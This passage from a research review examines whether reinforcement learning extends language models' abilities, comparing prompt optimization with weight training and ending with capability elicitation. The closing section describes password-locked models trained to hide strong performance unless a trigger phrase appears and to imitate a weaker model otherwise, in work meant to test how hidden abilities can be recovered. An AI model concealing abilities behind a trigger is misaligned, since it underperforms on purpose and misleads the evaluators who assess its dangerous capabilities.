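The question-by-question count by Wu, Xuan and colleagues only partly supports this. ProRL lost more questions than it gained, and the starting model, given thousands of attempts, also showed the graph-colouring skill that had looked new.

Yao and colleagues propose that both sides are right about different stages of training, with coverage shrinking at first and growing later. They analyse a model that chooses among several options. If advantages are measured against the average reward, the expected push on option v simplifies to

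push on v ∝ π(v) × (r(v) − r̄)

where π(v) is the probability that the model chooses v, r(v) is the reward v earns on average, and r̄ is the model's average reward over all options. For example, suppose that a model can begin a solution in three ways:

| First step | Leads to the right answer | Probability early in training | Push early | Probability later | Push later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
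| Familiar | half the time | 50% | +0.120 | 98.5% | −0.0025 |
| Rare | always | 1% | +0.007 | 1% | +0.0050 |
| Useless | never | 49% | −0.127 | 0.5% | −0.0025 |

Early on, training pushes the familiar step 16 times as strongly as the rare one, because the model tries it more often. Once the familiar step dominates, it earns about the average reward, and training begins to favour the rare step. But this only happens if the model still samples the rare step by then. Each time the familiar step succeeds, the update lowers the probability of all the others, and a step that the model never samples gets no credit of its own.

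The account also holds only if the rare step leads to more reward than the familiar one. If both always led to the right answer, a pass-or-fail reward wouldn't favor the rare one. The account also doesn't explain how training gets started on a problem where every attempt fails.

Yao and colleagues demonstrate the two stages in a simulation with three options. Their main results on real models only compare coverage before and after training, so they don't show whether it falls and then recovers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems with four methods, including standard GRPO and a variant that learns only from attempts with negative advantages. On AIME 2025, GRPO left pass@256 at the base model's 46.7% (14 of 30 problems), while the variant raised it to 66.7% (20 problems). On MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions outside the training domain, GRPO lowered pass@256 from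 100% to 90.6%, while the variant kept it at 100%.

So the choice of algorithm affects how much coverage the model keeps. But the variant also made the model's outputs much more random than the base model's. More varied guesses are more likely to include a correct answer by chance within 256 attempts, so some of the six extra problems may not reflect better reasoning.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fits S-shaped curves to accuracy on held-out problems as training compute grows. Some changes to the training recipe raised the level at which the curve flattened, while others mainly changed how quickly training reached it. A plateau under one recipe is therefore not necessarily a limit set by the base model, though the curves also suggest that adding compute to a fixed recipe eventually brings little improvement. The paper is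 sometimes cited as evidence that more RL expands what a model can do, but the curves track average accuracy, which can rise from 50% to 60% without the model solving any problem that was out of the base model's reach.

### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a set of functions that change a string of letters, for example by reversing or repeating it. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, and the model could see each function's definition while learning it. They then hid the definitions and asked the model for the output of nested functions, such as func_2 applied to the result of func_16. They designed the problems so that pretraining data would not contain them.

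RL on problems that combine two functions raised the model's accuracy on three-function problems from near zero to about 30%, and on four-function problems to about 15%, although training included neither kind. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own successful attempts, did not produce these gains. RL on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. The skill learned from two-function problems also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, provided the model had already learned the puzzle's basic skills.

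*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), a blog post about the paper of the same title, reports that the starting model's pass@k caught up with the trained model's as the number of attempts grew on problems with one function and, to a lesser extent, two. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments. On harder problems, with three or more functions, the trained model kept a large lead. A benchmark on which the base model already does well can therefore hide what training has added.

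The model probably scored near zero at the start because it didn't routinely work from the inside out and carry each result forward. A model that did this and got each function right 90% of the time would solve 73% of three-function problems. A prompt that spelled out these steps might have produced some of the same gain. The experiment is therefore better evidence that RL can get past the base model under an ordinary prompt than under the best possible prompt.

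Later studies disagree about whether RL can teach composition from scratch. *Select and Improve* (2026) used problems that chain together calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. RL on chains of three to five calculations brought large gains when the fine-tuning data had included chains of two. When the data had included no chains, RL brought no improvement, although the model could do the individual calculations.

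Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, are more sceptical. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, and Llama-3.1-8B, to write programs from 119 basic operations on grids. Fine-tuning taught the models to combine operations, and RL maintained this ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations. The success of fine-tuning depended on whether its examples could be solved by a shortcut. A handful of examples without shortcuts was enough, while ten times as much data with shortcuts did nothing.

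The zero-signal problem may explain part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues ran RL on two-function problems, which their starting model could already solve with enough attempts. In *Select and Improve*, RL began with chains of at least three parts, so a model that had never seen a chain may have failed in nearly every group. The zero-signal problem doesn't explain why Ma and Anand found no greater depth after fine-tuning had already taught the models to combine operations.

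There is more agreement that training on skills separately is not enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the models rarely solved problems that required two skills together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on tasks that combine skills also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

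Developers can build such training data from existing problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two mathematics problems so that solving one requires the answer to the other. After RL on these joined problems, a model with 4 billion weights averaged 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, accuracy was 78% compared with 58%. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether coverage grew. The models could evidently solve many of the chains without training on joined problems.

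Some combinations are also harder for models than others of the same depth. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented each Countdown solution as a tree that shows which results feed into which. RL helped models solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and puzzles whose solutions had new tree shapes. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained weak on trees with most of the operations in the right-hand branch.

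### What pretraining has to supply

With an ordinary language model, nobody can be sure that a "new" skill was missing from the pretraining data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by pretraining their own 12-layer transformer on an invented grammar. Its rules replace one letter with several, or several with one. If one rule lets the model shorten "ae" to "c" and another lets it shorten "bc" to "a", it can reduce "bae" to "a" in two steps. The pretraining data contained long series of single steps in both directions. RL then rewarded the model for reducing a string to a target letter.

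The model could write at most 256 tokens. Problems at difficulty 1 fit within this limit when solved one step at a time, and each higher level needed one more step than the level below. To solve the harder problems, the model had to find shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a". Abdulsalam and colleagues could use the grammar to check whether each shortcut was valid.

| Difficulty | Problems the pretrained model solved in 1,024 attempts |
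|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 16 |
| 2 | 3 of 16 |
| 3 | 1 of 16 |
| 4 | 0 of 16 |
| 5 | 0 of 16 |

After RL, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts, although its training had gone no higher than difficulty 3. At first RL only made the single steps more reliable. Valid shortcuts that merge successive steps began to spread around iteration 5,000 and became more common than single steps by about iteration 12,500. Stopping the experiment at iteration 5,000 would have revealed little except sharpening, which supports the argument that short training runs can miss new abilities.

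Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off. It also produced many more invalid shortcuts, because it copies everything in a successful attempt, including mistakes that happened to do no harm. GRPO compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. Rejection fine-tuning would imitate the shortcut twice, whereas GRPO would make it less likely.

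The researchers then varied the pretraining data. RL produced shortcuts only if the data often contained several shortening steps in a row. When they kept the overall share of shortening steps the same but made such runs rarer, RL largely failed to find shortcuts. So the base model needed training in applying the rules one after another, as well as in the individual rules.

A second experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. Fine-tuning first taught the model to remove one gate at a time. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within its output limit, but rarely solved larger ones even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, with only 16 attempts per circuit, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also applied one kind of shortcut correctly on seven of nine circuits, although neither the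 fine-tuning nor the RL had required it.

These experiments are the clearest evidence that RL can build a procedure the starting model practically never produces. But the harder problems are hard because of the output limit. The fine-tuned Qwen model solved nearly all the circuits that fit within the limit, so a harness that let it write more would probably have helped it solve many of the others one gate at a time. A longer limit would have helped the grammar model less, since it failed six of the 16 problems that did fit. RL taught both models a shorter method, which is useful when output is limited, but the experiments don't show that the models can now solve problems that no amount of step-by-step work would have solved.

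### Curricula with help from a teacher

Cai and colleagues try to make problems solvable before RL starts. They sample a model 256 times on each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes. A stronger teacher model then writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the student rarely or never solves. They fine-tune the student on these solutions, then train it with RL on a range of problems that includes the hardest ones and usually enough easier ones to provide successes. They run the whole procedure three times, sampling again each time.

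The researchers tested five models with 7 or 8 billion weights on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counted separately for each model, the base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. They also lost 38 problems that the base models had solved. By contrast, the models that Wu, Xuan and colleagues examined all lost more problems than they gained.

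These results are hard to credit to RL because the model also received a teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger model can extend coverage by itself, and the main comparison includes no model that received the teacher's solutions without RL.

The base models' scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek distilled specifically for reasoning, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% in 256 attempts. Qwen2.5-7B solved 40% in 256 attempts and only 52% after the curriculum. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a Qwen2.5 base model of the same size solved 23 of the 30 problems, or 77%, though possibly with more attempts. Something in the set-up, such as the prompt or a limit on answer length, may have lowered the base models' scores. If so, part of the apparent expansion came from eliciting abilities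 the base models already had.

The curriculum didn't always beat ordinary RLVR either. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. The paper's figures for first-attempt accuracy are also unreliable, because Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score after the curriculum is 63.9% in the main results and 46.1% in the appendix.

### Searching over weights

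A training method can also search over weights instead of waiting for the model to sample a success. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Capability Boundary*, do this for agents that answer questions by searching the web and running code. For each difficult question they attach a small set of extra weights to the model, change these at random, run the agent and see whether a loss goes down. The estimated direction of change is

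ĝ = [F(θ + μu) − F(θ)] / μ × u

where F is the loss, u is a random direction and μ is the size of the step. The update moves against ĝ, towards changes that lowered the loss. This is called zeroth-order optimization because it uses only values of the loss and never calculates its gradient. When the adjusted agent finds a good solution, the researchers add the whole attempt to a training set, and later fine-tune the shared model on it.

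Liu and colleagues get around the zero-signal problem through their choice of loss. They take the agent's search and reasoning, replace its final answer with the correct one, and measure how much probability the model assigns to that answer. A failed attempt that turned up useful evidence therefore scores better than one that found nothing. If the loss were pass-or-fail and every attempt failed, random changes to the weights would provide no training signal either.

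Training raised the share of 304 training questions that the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 agent answered correctly on the first attempt from 22.0% to 53.9%, a gain of 97 questions. The researchers gave the original agent 45 attempts at each of these 97, the same number of runs their search used, and it failed every attempt on 62 of them. This is a weaker test than the 1,024 attempts used elsewhere, because 45 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 6.5%. The trained agent had also learned from solutions to these same questions.

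GAIA, a separate benchmark for AI assistants, is a fairer test. The original agent solved 31.1% of its questions within eight attempts, the agent trained with ordinary RL solved 39.8%, and the new method solved 41.7%. Ordinary RL therefore achieved most of the gain. The new method had a clearer advantage on 50 difficult questions, solving 23 compared with 16 for RL. But the RL agent was rewarded only for its final answer, so the comparison does not separate the effect of searching over weights from that of the more informative loss.

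### The comparison with game-playing systems

In their blog post about the string experiments, Yuan and colleagues cite AlphaZero as the best-known case of a system that learned strategies from scratch. It began with random play and ended up beating human experts at Go. A random player would beat an expert so rarely that no feasible number of attempts would produce a win, so RL is not limited in general by what the starting system can do.

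The comparison is less encouraging for language models because AlphaZero gets its reward from playing against itself. Even two random players produce a winner and a loser, so it can learn from the first game. Its opponent improves as it does, which keeps its chance of winning near one half, where a group of attempts is most likely to be informative according to the formula of Cai and colleagues. A mathematics problem, by contrast, doesn't get easier when the model is weak, and a random string of tokens is practically never a correct proof. AlphaZero also looks ahead before each move and learns from the results of that search as well as from who won.

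Language also involves far more choices than Go. A Go player has at most 361 points on which to place a stone, while a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has that many options for each token. This allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens, and, as Yao and colleagues point out, the number grows exponentially with length. Pretraining makes the search feasible by giving most of these sequences a negligible probability. But it can also make useful, unfamiliar approaches so unlikely that the model never samples them during reinforcement learning, a problem that a system starting from random play doesn't have.

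### Small open models and frontier models

Among small open models, the best-supported case of RL getting past the base model is composition, where the model learns to combine steps it can already do individually. The training problems require these combinations, and the base model solves some of the problems often enough to earn a reward. The strongest evidence comes from artificial tasks, because researchers can control what the model has already learned only in those tasks. On mathematics benchmarks, gains in coverage are smaller or depend on a teacher, and they are harder to separate from the effects of lucky guesses and badly prompted base models.

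Much less is known about frontier models. The coverage comparisons described here used models with at most 32 billion weights. Frontier developers mostly don't publish their base models or how much RL they use, so outside researchers can't give the base model a thousand attempts at each problem and compare it with the RL-trained model.

The small-model results don't show whether RL would add more or less to a stronger base model. A stronger base model would occasionally solve more of the hard problems, so fewer groups of attempts would be wasted, and a larger budget might let training reach the later stage that Yao and colleagues describe. But a stronger base model would also leave fewer problems unsolved after many attempts. If a developer also trains on solutions from other models, even a large gain in coverage after pretraining would not show that RL produced it.

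## On the same task, do changes to text or changes to weights go further?

Most of the experiments so far changed either the text or the weights. A few studies have tried both with the same model on the same problems. In those studies, changing the text has usually improved results more when training was short, and changing the weights has usually improved them more when it was long.

### How GEPA revises a prompt

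*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the optimizer of that name and compared it with GRPO. GEPA works on systems that may call a model several times with different prompts. In a fact-checking system, for example, one prompt is for summarizing the documents found so far and another is for writing the next search query.

GEPA divides its examples into a feedback set and a selection set. It starts with a pool that contains only the original system, and repeats these steps until its budget runs out:

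1. Pick a system from the pool, and one of its prompts to revise.
2. Run the system on three examples from the feedback set. Record the model's reasoning and tool calls, the score, and any comments from the evaluator, such as a compiler error or a list of documents that the search missed.
3. Give this record to a language model, which diagnoses the failures in words and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the revised system on the same three examples, and discard the revision if the score has not improved.
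5. Otherwise, test the revised system on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the system with the best average on the selection set.

Always revising the system with the best average could leave a search stuck on one strategy, so GEPA chooses among the systems that score highest on at least one example in the selection set. It drops any that another system equals or beats on every example, then picks at random from the rest, favouring those that score highest on more examples. On four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the system with the best average.

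### GEPA against GRPO

The comparison used Qwen3-8B on six tasks. HotpotQA and HoVer require several rounds of searching Wikipedia. In PUPA, the model must get help from an outside model without revealing a user's personal details. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output, and the other two tasks test mathematics. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for each task.

| Task | Original system | After GRPO | After GEPA | Rollouts for GEPA |
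|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks, but its lead on LiveBench-Math is less than one question out of about 123. GRPO's lead on AIME, the sixth task, is also only about two problems out of 30. The large differences are on the two search tasks.

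On those tasks, GEPA had more to learn from because the evaluator's feedback identified the documents still missing, while GRPO received only a score. The original prompt was also very bare. For the second search on HotpotQA, it was only an instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary. In a parallel experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA turned this into detailed instructions, which explain that the first search often covers only one of the things the question asks about, and that the new query should look for the missing part instead of paraphrasing the question.

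Prompts developed with one model also helped another. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that GEPA had developed with Qwen3-8B, its average score rose by 9.0 points. Prompts that GEPA developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it by 12.2 points. So most of the benefit came from information about the tasks, not from wording that happens to work on one set of weights.

### What a win at a limited budget proves

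GEPA gained 20 points on HotpotQA without changing the weights, so the original system had at least that much headroom. GRPO reached 43.3% in one training run of 24,000 rollouts, and a longer or better run might go much further. Both scores are lower bounds on what the methods can reach, so comparing them cannot show whether text or training has the higher ceiling.

Changing text alone also cannot have a higher ceiling than changing text and weights together, because a developer who can change both can always use the best prompt and leave the weights as they are. The comparison therefore shows which method improves a system faster, which developers often need to know when each rollout is expensive.

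GRPO may also have been at a disadvantage. Agrawal and colleagues trained only a small LoRA correction to the weights, although full fine-tuning on a simpler version of HoVer left a similar gap. They describe accumulating gradients for 20 steps before each update. If these steps are the same as the training run's 500, GRPO updated the weights only 25 times. They say recent studies with GRPO use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts.

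### Fast-Slow Training

Tiwari and colleagues trained for much longer. Their method, Fast-Slow Training (FST), alternates between GEPA and RLVR, and they compare it with GEPA alone and RLVR alone. Agrawal is also a lead author of this study, so it is not an independent test of GEPA.

In each FST cycle, GEPA first uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to revise the prompts for the model's current weights, producing four or eight prompts that do well on different problems. RLVR then updates the weights for six steps. In each step, the model makes eight attempts at every problem, divided equally among the prompts. The algorithm calculates the advantages across all eight attempts, so the model can learn from the whole group even when only one prompt leads to a success. The next cycle revises the prompts to suit the changed weights.

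The study has three main tasks. In CodeIO, the model predicts the output of a Python function. In HoVer-hard, it reads a claim and a summary of the documents found so far, and writes one more search query. The third task, Polaris, is a set of mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B already did too well on mathematics to leave room for improvement, so the researchers fine-tuned a weaker starting model for that task.

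The first four columns of the table show measured accuracy on CodeIO and HoVer-hard. The last two show limits that Tiwari and colleagues estimated by fitting curves.

| Task | Original | Better prompt only | RL only | Both | Fitted limit, RL only | Fitted limit, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 22.8% | 30.2% | 41.4% | 43.7% | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| HoVer-hard | 2.6% | 10.1% | 19.7% | 22.9% | 17.3% | 25.0% |

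A better prompt added about seven points on each task, and RL added 17 to 19. These results support the paper's claim that text alone typically cannot match the gains from changing the weights. They also seem to contradict the earlier result on HoVer, where GEPA beat GRPO by almost 14 points.

The length of training probably explains much of the difference. In the new study, each RL step on these two tasks used 256 rollouts, so the 24,000 rollouts GRPO had in the earlier study would have lasted only 94 steps. The CodeIO figure for RL comes from step 1,100, after about 280,000 rollouts. The starting prompts were also better this time. The CodeIO prompt already told the model to trace the function step by step and keep track of changing values, so GEPA had less to add. GEPA also had only one prompt to improve on HoVer-hard, compared with four in the earlier system.

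The claim about text still rests on one optimizer and a few tasks, and GEPA may not have found the best prompts.

### How firm are the fitted limits?

Tiwari and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the accuracy of each run. The curve has the same form as the *EdgeBench* curves described earlier, except that it starts from the model's accuracy before training. On Polaris, the fitted limit, where the curve flattens, was 49.2% for both methods together and 46.4% for RL alone.

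These limits are extrapolations, and no model in the study reached 47.4% on CodeIO or 25.0% on HoVer-hard. The 17.3% limit fitted for RL alone on HoVer-hard is too low, because the best RL checkpoint scored 19.7%. Choosing the best checkpoint favours lucky scores, but RL still exceeded the limit. FST's measured lead over RL is 2.3 points on CodeIO and 3.2 on HoVer-hard, smaller than the leads of 4.4 and 7.7 points implied by the fitted limits.

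The larger Qwen3-32B gave a similar result. It also began at 2.6% on HoVer-hard, and after 300 steps its best scores were 22.3% with FST and 21.0% with RL alone. The fitted limit for RL was 19.9%, again below its best score.

The evidence that FST learns faster is stronger. On CodeIO and HoVer-hard, FST matched RL's best score in a third as many steps. Even counting the rollouts GEPA needs, it used about half as many as RL. On Polaris the saving was only 16%.

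### What the combined gain implies for both ceilings

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether FST's lead came simply from having a better prompt. They ran GEPA once on the original model and kept its best prompt fixed during RL. The model ended at 41.5% on CodeIO and 19.3% on HoVer-hard, almost the same as RL with the original prompt. GEPA's prompt had added seven points before training, so RL must have taught the model much the same things as the prompt. Giving GEPA a larger budget before training made no difference.

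The reverse order, RL and then GEPA, worked better. On a separate HoVer-hard test, RL alone scored 16.4%, and running GEPA on the trained model raised this to 19.3%. The RL-trained weights could therefore do more than their score with the training prompt indicated. FST scored 21.2% on the same test.

The researchers also tested FST's weights and prompts separately. On HoVer-hard, the original weights with an optimized prompt scored 10.6%, and FST's weights with the original prompt scored 11.6%. On CodeIO, FST's weights scored 43.1% with their own optimized prompt but only 25.1% without one, barely above the untrained model. Training had mostly taught the model to use the instructions it was given during training. On Polaris, training contributed more than the prompt, raising accuracy from 20.0% to 47.2% with the original prompt. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the starting model there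 was poor at following instructions and so gained little from better ones.

Training can therefore raise the best score that a prompt is known to reach. The original model scored about 30% on CodeIO with one optimized prompt, and the trained model scored 43% with another. A reinforcement learning run that levels off under one prompt has not necessarily reached the limit of either the method or the weights. The results fit the view that the weights limit what text can do, but they also show that a developer who only trains the model may stop well short of that limit.

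Training can also make later training less effective. When a model trained with RL on Polaris was then trained with RL on HoVer-hard, its score fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. A model trained with FST on Polaris learned HoVer-hard nearly as well as an untrained one. But FST did not always score higher than plain RL when a model learned several tasks in a row. In one sequence ending with HoVer, RL scored 49.0% on HoVer and FST scored 45.6%.

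### Prompts that give RL its first successes

When every attempt at a problem fails, better text can sometimes produce the first success that RLVR needs. Tiwari and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which 25 chains of points start from the same source. The model sees a shuffled list of the connections and must write the path to a given destination. Qwen3-4B solved none of 50 puzzles, with 16 attempts at each.

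The reward stayed near zero for about 250 steps with RL alone, but began to rise around step 50 with FST. With GEPA's early prompts, the model solved only a few puzzles, but those successes were enough for RL to learn from.

This counts against the ceiling argument in its "feasible sampling" sense, at least for a budget of 16 attempts. The case is weaker with a larger budget. RL alone eventually started to improve the model, so the model must have solved some puzzles in the roughly 64,000 rollouts of the first 250 steps. The puzzle is also easy to solve backwards. Only the source has more than two connections, so a model that traces the path from the destination never has to choose between chains. One sentence of advice could turn a difficult search into a series of steps that the model can already do.

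### Training on a single open problem

In scientific discovery, a system needs only one excellent solution, and it doesn't matter how well the model does on anything else. AlphaEvolve searches for such solutions with frozen models. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model should keep learning during the search. Its method, TTT-Discover, applies reinforcement learning to the one problem being solved.

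Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which would favour safe solutions. TTT-Discover instead maximises

J_β = log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the reward, E is the average over the model's attempts, and a larger β gives more weight to the best results. Suppose that one approach always earns 0.8, while another earns 1.0 once in ten attempts and nothing otherwise. The first has the higher average, 0.8 compared with 0.1. With β = 20, however, the first gets a value of 16 and the second about 17.7, so training favours the approach that sometimes produces something better. The method also starts new attempts from promising earlier solutions.

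The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 steps of 512 attempts on each problem, at a cost of about $500. The trained model beat the previous best results on most of the problems. On a number theory problem posed by Erdős, it lowered the best known bound to 0.380876. AlphaEvolve had reached 0.380924, and the best human result was 0.380927. It also wrote a program for an A100 graphics chip that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry in a competition.

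The comparison with AlphaEvolve does not isolate the effect of training, because the two systems used different models. So Yuksekgonul and colleagues also gave frozen gpt-oss-120b the same 25,600 attempts, once as independent samples and once with OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve. But they acknowledge that OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many responses hit the length limit before finishing. OpenEvolve also chooses earlier solutions differently, so a gap between it and TTT-Discover could come from the search as well as the weights.

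The more recent *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It kept the weights fixed and let the system revise a memory as it searched. This method found better solutions than training across five tasks and two search frameworks, one of them TTT-Discover's. Within TTT-Discover's framework, it passed the trained models' final scores in 25 steps or fewer on all three tasks. With Qwen3-8B, it also needed 83% to 85% less computation. It also beat the same search without a memory, so the improvement came from the memory and not just from sampling a frozen model.

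The memory result is good evidence that TTT-Discover's gains don't require changing the weights. It doesn't settle which approach has the higher limit, because both studies stop after a fixed amount of search and report only the best solution, which partly depends on luck. *HarnessTTT* (2026) credits TTT-Discover and a similar method, ThetaEvolve, with strong records among models of up to ten billion weights, and describes the programs found by searches with frozen models as state of the art.

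*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) combines the two approaches. It trains a small model to suggest changes to a solution, and a frozen model carries them out. Training updates only the small model's weights, so that it gives the frozen model better text. This separates choosing a strategy from executing it, whereas a single reward for the finished solution mixes the two.

### Outside tests of GEPA

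Other groups have had mixed results with GEPA. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) tested it on two self-hosted models. With a DeepSeek model, GEPA significantly raised accuracy on MATH-500, from 85.2% to 90.8%, while a prompt written by hand added a statistically insignificant 2.0 points. Part of GEPA's gain came from instructions about the expected answer format, such as giving exact values instead of decimals, which turned near misses into matches. The paper cautions that this was a single optimization run and another might not do as well.

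*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tested GEPA as an alternative to training Qwen3-8B to endorse a user's actions only when people would. GEPA revised the system prompt with a budget of about 8,000 evaluations, and GPT-5 mini wrote the revisions. None of them beat the original prompt.

A better prompt may still exist, but GEPA's method gets little useful information from this kind of task. The score records only whether the model's verdict matched one person's in each case. If people judge similar cases differently, a failed example doesn't show the optimizer a rule to put in the prompt.

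### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

A weak starting prompt can account for most of the apparent gain. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that made GPT-5 Mini worse at AIME 2025. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer. An optimizer that started from this prompt could gain 66 points just by removing the trivia. A fair comparison should therefore start both methods from a competent prompt and optimize a prompt for the trained model too.

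Who writes the prompts also affects the comparison. GPT-5.2 is much stronger than Qwen3-8B and can put its own knowledge into them, while RL has no such teacher. A prompt's origin doesn't affect the theoretical ceiling, but when methods are compared, a stronger prompt writer helps text in the same way that a teacher's solutions helped training in the previous section. In the original comparison, Qwen3-8B wrote its own revisions, so GEPA's wins there don't depend on a stronger writer.

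The evidence on this point is less clear for FST. GPT-5.2 was also the standard writer in the test that optimized the prompt once before RL, which brought no lasting benefit. But in FST, GPT-5.2 keeps revising the prompt during training to correct the mistakes that remain. Tiwari and colleagues also tried LANPO, which shows the model reflections on its own earlier attempts and uses no outside writer. It reached 37.9% on CodeIO, below RL alone. LANPO differs from FST in other ways too, so the cleanest test would be FST with Qwen3-8B as its own writer.

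Using the same number of rollouts does not equalize compute either, because RL also has to compute weight updates and GEPA has to run the model that writes the revisions. On CodeIO, an FST step took 329 seconds and an RL step 163, so FST saved only about a third of the time even though it needed a third as many steps. Once optimization is finished, a long prompt adds compute to every query, unlike trained weights. If a developer expects millions of queries, training may therefore use less compute overall even if it needs many more rollouts.

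When a prompt is selected from many candidates, it can also win by luck. GEPA's selection set had only 45 AIME problems. If ten prompts all had a true accuracy of 30%, the best of them would score about 40% on those problems by chance. Agrawal and colleagues used a separate test set, which keeps this luck out of the reported score, but GEPA may still have picked the wrong prompt. On IFBench, where the test contains kinds of instructions absent from the selection set, a variant of GEPA that merges prompts scored 28.2%, below the original system's 36.9%. Reinforcement learning has the same problem when researchers report the best of many checkpoints.

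One method's lead over another can also depend on the settings used. On HoVer-hard, FST scored 19.8% with four prompts, about the same as RL alone, and 21.9% with eight. On CodeIO, FST had almost no advantage with GEPA's original settings, and the researchers got larger gains after changing them. A difference of two or three points is weak evidence that one method is better unless both were tuned similarly and run several times.

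## How can an ability be in the weights if ordinary prompts do not show it?

A test score is a lower bound on what a model's weights can do, because a model that fails under every prompt people have tried may still succeed under another. Repeating the test with the same prompt doesn't rule this out. After 300 failures in a row, the success rate under that prompt is probably below 1%, but it could be 90% under another.

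Tests for dangerous abilities can miss those that ordinary prompts do not show. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says such tests should find the score that a motivated attacker could reach with better prompts, fine-tuning or more computation. It also says there will always be another way to raise the score, so evaluators have no clear point at which to stop trying.

Researchers can check how well a method draws out abilities only if they already know what the model can do. They can hide an ability on purpose, so they know the model has it, and then test whether the method brings it back.

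### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it responds well to typical inputs for a task. It possesses the ability if some "reasonable" prompt gets it to respond well, but the prompt must not supply the ability itself. For translating French words, telling the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French dictionary in the prompt is not.

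The researchers fine-tuned models with about 7 billion weights to answer well when a password surrounded the question and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The password was usually "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most training examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, which taught the models to respond only to the right one. They then tried to recover the strong answers without the password.

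For programming and competition mathematics, fine-tuning on a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions were not much better than four. One solved problem cannot teach a model to program, so the ability must have already been in the weights. The models also recovered quickly at explaining mistakes in code, but they stayed below their performance with the password.

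Recovering the hidden ability to answer MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, took a few hundred training examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that each example teaches less because the answer is a single letter rather than a whole solution. A choice among four options carries at most two bits, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits. One 300-token program would carry as much at two bits per token. The number of examples needed is therefore a poor measure of how deeply an ability is hidden.

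The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Training the locked models on solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, often left them far below their performance with the password, no matter how many solutions they trained on. Training on one branch of mathematics also recovered performance in the others, usually even when each branch had its own password.

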